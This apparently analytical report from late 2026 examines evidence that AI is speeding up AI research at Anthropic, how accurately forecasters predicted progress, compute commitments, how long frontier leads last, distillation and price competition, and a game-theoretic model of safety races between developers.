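In informal Slack polls, Anthropic employees said the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, double what they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. According to Infobae, METR considered these answers very weak evidence because employees gave them with little thought and because an individual's productivity gain is not the same as the company's.

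Even if such an answer is accurate, the overall effect could be much smaller. Suppose AI makes 60% of a researcher's work 12 times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged. The job then takes 45% of the original time (40% plus 5%), so the researcher is about 2.2 times as fast. Researchers who work faster may also have to wait for the same chips to run their experiments.

People also misjudge their own speed. In METR's early 2025 trial, programmers believed that AI was making them faster, but their tasks took 19% longer with it (METR 2025). A later survey asked separately about speed and value (METR 2026). Someone who uses AI to make ten charts in an hour may finish a day's work very fast but add little value if nobody would have wanted the charts otherwise. The 349 technical workers surveyed estimated that AI had raised the value of their work by a factor of 1.4 to 2, though METR doubted even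 these estimates.

An earlier poll at Anthropic had suggested that Mythos Preview made employees four times as productive. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asked the company to publish the poll question and say how long people had spent answering. Anthropic evidently did not take the answers literally, because it put the overall speed-up of its research at well under twofold in the model's system card.

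The amount of code written is a more objective measure, though it also needs interpretation. Anthropic's staff added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. METR's Thomas Kwa (2026) argued that, under standard economic assumptions, this meant coding agents had at least doubled a researcher's output. His calculation assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and some of his colleagues disagree with his conclusion.

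Tests of research skills don't rely on self-assessment. Anthropic regularly asks new models to make a piece of training code run faster. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026, Tom's Hardware reported. On CORE-Bench, which tests whether a model can reproduce published research from the original code and data, success rose from about 20% in 2024 to saturation fifteen months later, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. Models have clearly become much better at parts of AI research, but these tests don't measure how much those parts had been slowing the rest.

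### From METR's criticism in May to Anthropic's admission

In May, METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report and found that the evidence did not adequately support its conclusion. The report relied partly on a staff survey, which METR considered weak evidence of the level of risk because of its framing, small sample and coarse questions. METR also objected that the argument overlooked the possibility that AI could substantially speed up research before it could do all of it. By November, METR believed that this had happened, with AI mainly assisting people.

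Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at the point where a year brings as much progress as two years would have at the earlier pace. Automation must also plausibly account for a substantial part of the increase, and the trend must seem likely to lead to further acceleration. In August the company reported a speed-up of "less than a factor of 2". *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) says that METR calculated the figure as 1.97 from the private version of the report. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations still leaned towards thinking that Anthropic had not crossed the threshold by mid-July.

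On 10 November, Anthropic told investors that it had now met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed from current ones. It is reasonable to count expectations, because benchmarks measure finished models, and by the time the scores show an acceleration, the research that caused it is months old. But Anthropic did not publish its forecasts, so the public cannot judge them.

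### The feedback argument and what could break it

Better models speed up AI research, and faster research produces better models sooner. In the full version of this loop, which AI researchers call recursive self-improvement, a model builds its successor without human help. A weaker version can operate while people still direct the work, as they do at Anthropic.

A loop alone does not guarantee acceleration, because research usually becomes harder as people use up the easier ideas. Suppose the first new generation of models takes 12 months, and each generation makes research 1.5 times as fast. The result depends on how much more research each generation requires than the last:

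| Research needed, relative to previous generation | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times | 12 months | 9.6 months | 7.7 months | 6.1 months |
| 1.5 times | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 1.8 times | 12 months | 14.4 months | 17.3 months | 20.7 months |

In the first row, AI progress speeds up further progress. In the last row, progress slows down even though AI helps a great deal; without that help, the fourth generation would take almost six years. Rodriguez describes a more extreme case than the first row, in which the time needed for each successive two years' worth of progress falls to one year, then six months, three months and six weeks. Eight years of progress at the old pace would then take less than two years.

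A shortage of compute could stop AI from speeding up its own development, even if AI produced endless good ideas. Researchers have to test ideas on chips, and a large training run takes weeks or months no matter how fast someone writes the code. If algorithms also need scale to work well, as in the second formula of *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a better algorithm may have to wait until the company has bought more hardware. The paper suggests this limit may not be fixed. Researchers may have developed methods that suit large scale because compute was growing fast, and might look for different ones if that growth stopped.

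Human judgment may also limit the pace, because people have to choose directions and check results as long as models remain weak at those tasks. A company can also slow the loop on purpose. Anthropic now waits 14 days before using any new model that advances the frontier for research on the model's successors, except for safety work, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

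METR looked for limits in algorithms, data, and compute for training and experiments, and found no evidence of one that would stop progress within 12 months. It has little confidence in this finding because its view changed several times as it received more information. Anthropic redacted the analysis. METR had expected diminishing returns and the dependence on compute to make a large acceleration difficult, but changed its mind after seeing the internal data.

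The public evidence shows that the rate of progress at one company has risen once. A self-sustaining loop would make the rate keep rising. A single comparison between two periods cannot distinguish that from a lasting but limited gain, but scores from the next few generations of models could, if Anthropic publishes them or lets METR do so.

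## Did forecasters expect this pace, and how do expectations steer spending?

Most forecasters expected language models to improve more slowly than they did. Developers have to forecast progress too, because they order chips and data centres long before they know what their next models will be able to do. If they expect too little progress, they run short of computing power, and if they expect too much, they still have to pay for what they ordered.

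### Who came closest

Todd (2026) scored 18 months of AI forecasts, including his own, in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best record of predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts came closer but also underestimated it. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd reckons that anyone who took a leader's "six months" to mean six to 18 months would have forecast well.

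In August 2025 Todd predicted that the best model would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. That was more optimistic than most forecasts, but models reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Revenue also rose faster than expected. Superforecasters thought OpenAI and Anthropic would together be earning $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but they had reached a rate of $100 billion by July.

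AI's progress in mathematics surprised most forecasters. In a survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers in December 2024, the median estimate was that AI would not solve a problem as hard as the Millennium problems until about 2054. A year later, the median expert in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) gave a 60% chance that AI would solve one, or substantially help to, by 2040. That is equivalent to a constant chance of about 6% a year over 15 years, and OpenAI published its computer-checked proof on the Navier–Stokes problem within a year of that survey. Events with a 6% chance sometimes happen, so a single surprise doesn't prove the experts wrong, though a run of surprises in the same direction is better evidence that they were.

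The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reviews predictions about a wide range of events, which the institute collected in 2022 from 169 superforecasters and subject experts. Of the 172 questions, 38 now have answers. Four of those were about AI scores on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading, and AI winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts gave them 24.6%. All four results depend on the same underlying progress, so they are weaker evidence of misjudgment than four independent mistakes would be. But the forecasters were not pessimistic about all technology, since they expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to become much cheaper than it did.

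People who followed AI closely did better over a shorter period. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports on 421 forecasters, most of whom the website AI Digest had recruited through social media and its newsletter. Half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. These are their median forecasts, made about a year ahead:

| Measure at the end of 2025 | Forecast | Outcome |
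|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (1 = human expert baseline) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, a set of hacking challenges | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple tasks on a computer | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

A few forecasters expected faster progress than occurred. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, described AI taking over its own development during 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who co-wrote the scenario, found that measurable progress had gone at about 65% of its pace, and they later raised this estimate to about 75%. But the scenario underestimated revenue, with the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was actually earning about $65 billion.

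### Why extending the recent trend worked

In mid-January 2026, the longest 50% time horizon on METR's tasks was about five hours. The forecaster Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted 24 hours by the end of the year and thought 40 hours would be high. In February, METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. By March, Cotra expected more than 100 hours by the end of the year (*I underestimated AI capabilities again*, Planned Obsolescence, 2026). She did not take the 12-hour estimate literally because its margin of error was wide, but Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of the 19 tasks longer than eight hours at least once, and ten months of the year remained.

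The two forecasts extend different trends. Going from five hours to 24 by December requires a doubling every five or six months, slightly faster than the average since 2019. Going from 12 hours to 100 requires a doubling about every 100 days, close to the rate METR had measured since 2024. Todd had made a similar mistake in early 2025, when he could not tell whether the faster trend would last and so often chose a number halfway between the two trends.

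The advice to "extrapolate the trend" is therefore incomplete, because forecasters must also choose which trend. The long-run trend would have been too slow here. Extrapolation also failed for revenue. Many of Epoch AI's forecasters expected revenue to double or triple in a year, but tripling the true starting figure of $6.4 billion gives only $19.2 billion. The recent trend worked because its drivers, including training compute and reinforcement learning, kept growing.

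Some forecasters who underestimated scores on Cybench had focused on how hard the test was instead of how fast scores were rising. Others probably extended the scores in a straight line, which is a mistake when they follow an S-shaped curve. For example, if a model starts at 2% and its odds of success double every three months, it scores about 4% after three months and about 25% after a year. Extending a straight line through the first two scores would give only about 10% after a year.

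| Months | 0 | 3 | 6 | 12 | 18 | 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 2% | 4% | 8% | 25% | 57% | 84% |

After six months, a straight line through the first and third scores would predict about 24% at the end of the second year. The true figure is 84%, although the underlying improvement never sped up. Todd says his forecasts became more accurate once he fully appreciated this effect.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament, individual forecasters could not beat a simple rule that extended current trends, or one that predicted no change. Many of the questions were about rare events or things that change slowly, so the tournament provides little evidence about whether extrapolation works in a field moving as fast as AI.

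### When the trend would mislead

A trend ends when something it depends on runs out. According to Twyman in *Daily AI Report from D.C.*, the podcaster Rob Wiblin calculated that Anthropic's revenue would equal the output of the world economy by early 2028 if it kept growing at its early-2026 rate. The growth had to slow, but nobody could tell from the calculation when it would. Lifland and Kokotajlo expect training compute and the number of researchers to grow more slowly, which would slow progress unless AI's own contribution to research makes up for it.

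Time horizon can also stop being a useful measure. Cotra points out that nobody can usefully split a one-hour debugging job among several people, but most year-long projects consist of many shorter pieces. If agents could reliably do 80-hour tasks and divide larger projects among themselves, their time horizon might suddenly become enormous, far above what the earlier trend would predict.

A good forecast of one ability may also be a poor guide to another. In *Hurtling through 2026* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026), Cotra scored ten predictions about specific tasks in August and judged that AI was reaching these milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had expected. Progress in mathematics was well ahead of her expectations, while progress in logistics was only about on schedule. She found no clear evidence that an agent had organised a child's birthday party from start to finish, and was sure that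 none had organised a wedding for 100 guests. She had chosen tasks that were easy to specify, which favours AI, so progress may have exceeded expectations by less in ordinary work.

### Paying for chips before the models exist

A developer planning a data centre has to predict demand several years ahead, and small differences in expected growth become large over that time. In spring 2026, Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* put OpenAI's annual revenue growth at three- to fourfold and Anthropic's at tenfold. Over two years, threefold annual growth multiplies revenue by 9, and tenfold growth multiplies it by 100. Starting from the same revenue, a developer that ordered capacity in proportion to revenue would need about 11 times as much in the second case.

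Waiting for better information is expensive when many buyers want chips at once. The price of compute had been falling by about 30% a year, but then it rose by 30% in four months. Cloud providers have reported more demand than they could serve, according to the Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the AI hype*. But Lovely observed in *Neomajni pesimisti napovedujejo pogubo* that companies are building data centres with no assurance that future demand will match them.

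The largest cloud companies have chosen to risk building too much computing capacity. AI Prophecy Index, a website that compiles its figures with the help of AI, puts their combined capital spending at about $224 billion in 2024 and $413 billion in 2025. It lists planned spending for 2026 of about $200 billion for Amazon, $190 billion for Microsoft, $180 to $190 billion for Alphabet and $125 to $145 billion for Meta.

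Anthropic's commitments to buy compute, which Mowshowitz put at roughly $800 billion, show what such a bet requires of a developer.

1. At September's rate of $65 billion a year, the commitments equal about 12 years of revenue.
2. Suppose the payments fall evenly over eight years. Anthropic would owe $100 billion a year, about one and a half times its September revenue.
3. If it wants compute to take no more than half of its revenue, it needs $200 billion a year, about three times the September rate.
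4. If revenue grows tenfold a year, Anthropic gets there in six months. If it triples every year, that takes about a year. At 50% a year it takes nearly three years, and compute uses up more than four-fifths of the revenue in the meantime.

The eight years are an assumption, and real payments probably start low and rise. A longer schedule would ease the pressure, but revenue would still have to grow fast. Better models are a developer's main way to attract customers and persuade existing ones to pay for more.

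This gives a developer a reason to release models sooner. If it pays $100 billion a year for compute, a three-month delay means paying $25 billion while customers have only the older models. Those models keep earning money, so the delay costs only the extra revenue the new one would have brought in. The developer can also raise money from investors or rent out spare capacity to cover the payments. If chips are scarce, it may delay a large model because it cannot serve enough customers. The commitments therefore create a strong need for revenue but do not determine when a particular model is released.

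### Designing products for the next model

A product team has the same problem on a smaller scale. Suppose it needs nine months to build an agent, and the best model today has a 50% horizon of three hours. At launch, the best model's horizon would be about eight hours if it doubles every 196 days, 13 hours at METR's rate since 2023, and 25 hours at its rate since 2024. If the team designs for three hours, it may spend months on software to work around weaknesses that the next model does not have, but designing for 25 hours risks launching a product that does not work. It is safer to build a product that is useful with the current model and improves when a new one replaces it.

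Customers may also not want what the model can do. OpenAI and Perplexity, an AI search company, launched web browsers with built-in agents in 2025, and both struggled to attract users, according to Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026). OpenAI's Instant Checkout, which it tested with the retailer Walmart, also disappointed. Walmart did better with an assistant inside its own app, which about half of the app's users have tried. Observer concludes that people accept agents more readily in services they already trust, which a correct forecast of capability would not have revealed.

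### Do leaders predict fast progress to raise money?

Bold forecasts can help a company attract the investment it needs for chips. In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, the AI critic Gary Marcus argues that predictions of imminent human-level AI have made the companies enormously wealthy on a promise they have not kept. But Todd found that company leaders' forecasts were only slightly too optimistic. The error should have been much larger if leaders mainly said whatever attracted investors.

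AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) seems to contradict him, because it counts only one of five settled forecasts as correct. The misses include predictions that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 (Musk), that agents would join the workforce that year (Altman), and that AI would write 90% of code (Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive).

Five well-known predictions are a very small sample, and one of the misses, about radiologists, did not come from a company leader. The method also differs from Todd's, since a forecast that comes true six months late is a miss in the ledger but a small error for Todd. Amodei's forecast came close at his own company, where the head of its coding product said in January 2026 that AI was writing almost all the code. Musk's forecast was much further off.

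The most ambitious forecasts are still unresolved. Anthropic predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027, and Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting* put the chance of that at about 6%. In January 2026 Amodei said the industry was six to 12 months from AI doing most software engineering from start to finish. Todd's score therefore covers the leaders' nearer and more modest claims better than the ones that would matter most to investors.

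AI company leaders have done worse at predicting the effects on society. Altman said in May 2026 that OpenAI had been roughly right about the technology but "pretty wrong" about its social and economic effects, including the loss of entry-level office jobs. The Decoder's *Sam Altman and Dario Amodei walk back their AI job apocalypse predictions* noted that both softened their warnings just as their companies prepared to go public. In Hindustan Times' *Big Tech Has Suddenly Flipped on the AI Jobs Wipeout Scenario* (2026), the economist David Autor offered two explanations, both of which could be true. Executives may have noticed that the labour market was changing less than they expected, or realised that it was bad business to say their product would destroy the economy.

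A forecast's accuracy doesn't reveal the motive behind it, because a forecast can be sincere, correct and good for fundraising all at once. A forecast can also help make itself true, because investors who believe a developer will make fast progress give it money for chips, which make fast progress more likely. Sceptical forecasters have no such influence, which may partly explain why company leaders have made more accurate forecasts than superforecasters.

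## How long does a lead last, and what is it worth?

Developers commit money for chips years ahead, but a leading model usually keeps its lead for only a few weeks. Epoch AI tracked which model had the highest score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) from GPT-4's release in March 2023 to June 2026. GPT-4 led for 352 days, until Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus. The longest lead since then was 98 days, held by OpenAI's o1. Seventeen models took the lead after GPT-4 and kept it for a median of about seven weeks.

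A short lead can be worth a lot if it wins customers who stay, but much less if rivals soon sell the same ability at a lower price.

### Leading models and leading companies

Epoch AI counts any rise in the top score as a change of leader. In its September 2026 scores, a new leader typically gained about two points on the previous one. On a benchmark with a slope of 0.1, a two-point gain raises an expected score of 50% to about 55%. The 90% interval around a recent leader's score extends two or three points in each direction, so some changes of leader may be due to chance. Epoch AI accepts that several leads would be moderately longer if it counted only statistically significant changes.

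GPT-5.5 Pro and Claude Fable 5 have swapped places twice on Epoch AI's index, though neither model changed. In June 2026, ProPakistani reported that Fable 5 led by a point. In the data published with Epoch AI's count of leads, GPT-5.5 Pro led by 0.3 points, with almost the same interval (158 to 170, against 158 to 169 for Fable 5). In the September scores, Fable 5 led again, by 0.8 points. GPT-5.5 Pro's lead either ended after 47 days or continued past Fable 5's release, depending on the version of the index.

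The count also treats a company that overtakes itself like one that overtakes a rival. These are the periods for which each company had the top model, worked out from the September scores:

| Company in front | From | Days |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 14 March 2023 | 352 |
| Anthropic | 29 February 2024 | 40 |
| OpenAI | 9 April 2024 | 72 |
| Anthropic | 20 June 2024 | 84 |
| OpenAI | 12 September 2024 | 200 |
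| Google DeepMind | 31 March 2025 | 16 |
| OpenAI | 16 April 2025 | 216 |
| Google DeepMind | 18 November 2025 | 23 |
| OpenAI | 11 December 2025 | 180 |
| Anthropic | 9 June 2026 | – |

Only nine of the 17 changes put a different company in front. In the other eight, OpenAI replaced its own model. OpenAI led for about 80% of the time between Claude 3 Opus and Fable 5, and three of its leads lasted about six or seven months. A typical model lost its lead within weeks, but OpenAI usually kept the lead with a newer model or regained it quickly.

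### How far behind the followers are

Epoch AI found that the best Chinese models trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months from 2023 to the end of 2025. The gap ranged from four months to 14, and was widest in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4. For each day, Epoch takes the best Chinese model and finds when the leading American model was last at that level, treating scores within one point as equal.

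Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 scored 157.3 in July 2026. GPT-5.4 Pro had passed that level on 5 March, so by the same rule K3 was about four and a half months behind. Moonshot claimed that K3 was comparable to the best American models, but Chris McGuire said in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* that the American and British governments judged it to be about six months behind in cyber capabilities.

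Most leading Chinese models have open weights, so the gap between open-weight and closed models is similar. Epoch AI put it at four months, or eight points, for January to May 2026, after an earlier estimate of three months and seven points. The four-month figure is generous because it counts an open-weight model as having caught up once the closed model is no longer significantly better. If the open-weight model must score higher, the gap is six months. Eight points take almost seven months at the frontier's rate of 14 points a year, so six months is probably the better estimate of how far behind users of open-weight models are.

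Open-weight models may be further behind the leading models than public tests suggest. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis posted on LessWrong, compared 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones. Contamination or heavier training towards public tests may inflate open-weight models' public scores. Some of the difference may instead come from the outside companies that run open-weight models for testers, since their software can reduce a model's performance. For particular skills, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the gap between these two ranges, at six to seven months in cyber capabilities and about seven months in reasoning about assembling IKEA furniture.

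All these comparisons use public models, so they understate the lead of a developer that keeps its best model for internal use. But the developer earns nothing from customers on that model until it is released.

### How followers keep up

A follower can improve more cheaply than the leader did. It can read about methods that work, skip the experiments that failed, and train on the leader's outputs. It can also wait to buy specialised data and RL environments (the simulated tasks in which models practise), which vendors often sell far more cheaply some months later. ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology, calls this "drafting", after the way cyclists save energy by riding close behind someone else.

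Distillation, or training on the outputs of a leader's models, happens on a large scale. Toner (2026) told a US Senate committee that Anthropic had detected over 16 million exchanges, through more than 24,000 accounts, that it judged to be distillation attempts by DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax. According to ChinaTalk, about 13 million of them came from MiniMax, which focused on agentic coding. In September 2026, Anthropic attributed another 151 million exchanges to Alibaba.

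American developers now hide their models' full reasoning and try to detect distillation. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its defences have cut the data distillers collect by 90% to 99%, though it expects attackers to find ways around them. Hiding the reasoning protects programming skills less well than mathematical ones, because customers can still see an agent's edits and commands, and a follower can run the code to check which attempts worked.

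ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese models would be 13 to 14 months behind without drafting, about twice the actual gap. The estimate builds on work by the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank:

1. The top American developers have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones.
2. Judging by how capability has risen with compute in the past, that advantage should be worth a lead of about 13 months.
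3. Distillation recovers about 6.5 months of it, which leaves a gap close to the one Epoch AI measured.

A rough calculation supports the 13-month figure. If more chips and better algorithms together raise effective compute about 11-fold a year, a 16-fold advantage equals about 14 months of progress.

The share that IFP attributes to distillation is less certain, because it relies on scarce evidence such as DeepSeek's own distillation experiments. ChinaTalk also suspects that unreleased models make the real American lead about two months longer than Epoch AI's figure. The gap would then be nine months, leaving only about four months of the 13-month compute advantage for all kinds of drafting to explain. Chinese developers may also have found more efficiencies themselves than the estimate allows for. ChinaTalk doubts this, since companies with more chips can run more experiments, and it notes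 that Chinese discoveries help American developers too.

Even the lower figure of four months is more than twice as long as the median model stays in the lead. Part of a leader's research spending therefore helps its competitors.

### Falling prices for the same ability

Once several companies can offer the same ability, its price falls quickly. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of a given level of benchmark performance fell by a factor of five to ten each year, because of competition, better hardware and more efficient algorithms. At that rate, the price falls by about half in four months, which is roughly how long an open-weight model takes to catch up under Epoch AI's more generous rule.

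*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) studied sales of models to software makers and other businesses through the marketplace OpenRouter and Microsoft's cloud. It found that open-weight models cost 90% less than closed models of the same measured intelligence. A later version estimated that the price of intelligence had fallen roughly a thousandfold in total.

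These figures describe the price of a fixed level of capability. Customers have mostly used the savings to buy better models. The later version, as quoted by asator in *LLMs werden radikal billiger*, reports that the median intelligence score of the models in use, weighted by tokens, rose from 0.30 to 0.44 during 2025. A leader can therefore keep charging a high price, but only if it keeps improving its models.

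Cutting the price of an existing model is a poor substitute for improving it. Demirer and colleagues estimate that the short-run price elasticity of demand is just above one. At an elasticity of 1.1, a 10% price cut would raise use by about 12% but revenue by only about 1%, and the developer would have to pay for the extra computing.

### Who switches, and who stays

In *Demand for LLMs*, Fradkin (2025) used daily OpenRouter data from January to April 2025 to see where the users of new models came from. Customers adopted better models quickly, and the initial jump in use levelled off within a few weeks. But new models did not always take users from rivals. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, use of its predecessor, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, fell, while use of OpenAI's and DeepSeek's models did not obviously change. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro gained users without a visible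 loss to any competitor, apparently because they brought in new demand.

Customers also kept using Claude 3.7 Sonnet more than Gemini 2.5 Pro, even though Claude cost $3 per million input tokens, compared with $1.25 for Gemini, and without extended reasoning scored 60.4% on a programming benchmark where Gemini scored 72.9%. Fradkin suggests that Claude may have had qualities the benchmark didn't measure, that customers may have trusted the brand, or that programming tools may have worked better with it.

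The evidence comes from three releases and a small part of the market. OpenRouter's sales were at most a little over $200,000 a day, or about $75 million a year, and its data leave out everyone who uses ChatGPT's own app. Gemini 2.5 Pro was also free at first, and its usage limits kept some customers from switching fully.

Fradkin found that the users of popular apps such as the programming tools Cline and Roo Code spread their requests over several models, while Demirer and colleagues found that most firms concentrate on one model, although more of them now try several. These findings can both be true, because an app serves many people who may each have a favourite. Firms that try a rival's model and then return to their usual one are able to switch, but often have no strong reason to.

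A company's reach also matters. Google can put its models into products that people already use, and a business can buy Claude through the cloud company that already holds its data. A company keeps these advantages even when another model moves ahead by two points.

Revenue growth supports the view that customers care about more than which model leads overall. Anthropic had no model at the top of the ECI between September 2024 and June 2026. Yet by spring 2026 its revenue had been growing about tenfold a year, compared with three- to fourfold for OpenAI, which led for most of that time. Claude models were unusually good at programming for their general level, and companies pay a lot for programming. Being best at programming probably earned Anthropic more than a higher average score would have.

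The leading companies' combined revenue, excluding Google, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised eightfold rate in early 2026, according to Todd. Much of that acceleration reflects Anthropic's growing share. If one company grows tenfold and another of equal size grows 3.5-fold, their combined revenue grows 6.75-fold, even though neither has sped up.

The value of a lead depends on how long the customers it attracts stay. Suppose a company with revenue of $65 billion a year, Anthropic's rate in September 2026, gains 10% more business by taking the lead. The extra business brings in about $0.9 billion if those customers leave after seven weeks and $6.5 billion if they stay for a year. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Spending that much makes sense only if customers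 stay longer than the lead lasts or if each model helps to build the next.

### DeepSeek-R1 and its rivals' response

DeepSeek published the weights of R1 on 20 January 2025. It came about four months after o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model, and scored higher on the ECI. It was three points below the full o1, which customers had been able to build into their products for only five weeks. The largest difference was in price. The last column shows what each model charged, at the list prices of the time, to read 200,000 tokens and write 20,000, including its reasoning:

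| Model | Release | ECI | Price per million tokens (input / output) | Cost of the job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 136.6 | $3 / $12 | $0.84 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | $15 / $60 | $4.20 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 20 January 2025 | 139.7 | $0.55 / $2.19 | $0.15 |
| o3-mini | 31 January 2025 | 141.5 | $1.10 / $4.40 | $0.31 |

DeepSeek charged about a 27th of o1's price for R1, which was slightly behind o1. Eleven days later OpenAI released o3-mini, which scored higher than R1, cost less than half as much as o1-mini and was available to free ChatGPT users. Altman praised R1, promised better models and said OpenAI would bring some releases forward.

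R1 was at most part of the cause. Before it came out, OpenAI had announced o3-mini in December and planned to launch it around the end of January. R1 may have influenced o3-mini's price, but prices were already falling. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) dates the start of faster, competition-driven price cuts to May 2024, when DeepSeek released V2 and OpenAI released GPT-4o. The paper's statistical test can show that the trend changed, but not why. Altman's promise to bring releases forward is the clearest evidence that R1 changed a rival's plans.

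On 27 January the chipmaker Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value, as investors feared that cheap models would need fewer chips. The largest cloud companies nevertheless spent far more on data centres and equipment in 2025 than in 2024. Two weeks after the fall, Altman wrote that the cost of a given level of AI drops about tenfold a year and that lower prices lead to much more use (quoted in Willison, 2025). The elasticity estimated by Demirer and colleagues gives this argument only weak support, because it implies that in the short run extra use barely makes up for the revenue lost to a price cut. Much of the growth in revenue since then must therefore have come from better models and new uses.

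R1 lowered what OpenAI could charge for reasoning at R1's level, but OpenAI's revenue kept growing. A follower can eliminate the profit on older capabilities without taking much of the market for the newest ones.

### Fiercer competition or smaller steps?

The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* presents Epoch AI's count as evidence of much fiercer competition, but also reports that the jumps between leaders have become faster and smaller. Smaller jumps would shorten leads even if nobody competed harder. At 14 points a year, a developer gains about two points per release if it releases a model every seven weeks, and 14 if it releases one a year. The median lead of seven weeks therefore doesn't show whether competition has become fiercer.

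The distance between the best model and the best one from any other company is a better test, because a company cannot narrow that gap by overtaking itself. The last column converts the points into time at 6 points a year for 2023 and 14 points a year afterwards:

| Date | Leader | Nearest rival company's model | Gap in points | Gap in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2023 | GPT-4 | Claude Instant | 5.1 | 10 months |
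| End of 2024 | o1 | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 7.5 | 6 months |
| End of 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro | 2.0 | 7 weeks |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.5 Pro | 0.8 | 3 weeks |

The early gaps are uncertain because few benchmarks cover the older models. The number of companies close to the leader has also grown. At the end of 2024, no other company was within 7.5 points of OpenAI, the leader at the time. By mid-August 2026, seven companies were that close to Anthropic, which then led: OpenAI, Google, xAI, Meta and the Chinese developers Moonshot, Alibaba and DeepSeek.

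Sales have also become less concentrated. Du reports that the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of companies' percentage market shares, fell from 4,558 to 2,086 in three years. That is like a market going from about two companies of equal size to about five.

Competition has therefore become fiercer, although the rapid turnover of leading models exaggerates the change. The gap can also reopen, as Claude Fable 5.2's record score in November 2026 suggests. Two months earlier, the top companies were close. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra vs Claude Fable 5.1* shows the two models tied at 53 on its own index at maximum effort. At low effort, Astra scored 46 at $0.82 per task, and Fable 5.1 scored 47 at $2.37. Customers have good reason to choose on price when scores are that close.

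## Why might a developer rush even when it would prefer to be careful?

A developer that launches early keeps most of the benefit, but other people share the risk. If it waits, a less careful rival may launch first, and the developer may lose its lead without making anyone much safer. Every company may therefore hurry even though all of them would prefer that everyone took more time. Researchers use the term "race dynamics" for this situation, in which each developer spends less time on safety than it would without rivals because it fears falling behind.

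Mathematical models show how a developer that would prefer to be careful can end up rushing, and when we should expect it not to. Whether it rushes depends on how dangerous rushing is and how much a lead is worth. Sometimes it depends only on what each company expects the others to do.

### Trading safety for a better chance of winning

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in *AI and Society* in 2016) models a race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins. Its project then succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

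A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures its hostility to rivals. The team does not care who wins if e = 0, and thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster if e = 1.

Suppose two teams know neither their own capability nor each other's. Both have chosen the same safety level s, so each has an even chance of winning. One team considers lowering its safety level by a tiny amount, ε.

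1. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ.
2. Winning is worth s to the team and losing is worth s(1 − e), so the difference is se. The better chance of winning is therefore worth εse/μ.
3. The team would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases it has now raised the chance of disaster by ε. This costs it ε/2.

The team keeps lowering its safety until the gain no longer exceeds the cost:

se/μ = 1/2, so s = μ/(2e)

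If the formula gives more than 1, both teams choose complete safety. With μ = 1 and e = 1, they choose a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%.

Both teams would do better if both chose complete safety. Each would have an even chance of winning with a project that was certain to succeed, for an expected payoff of 0.5, compared with 0.25 when both choose a safety level of 0.5. But neither can count on the other to stay completely safe. If one team does and the other drops to 0.9, the less careful team wins 59.5% of the time and raises its expected payoff to about 0.54. The careful team's payoff falls to about 0.41, which gives it a reason to cut its own safety.

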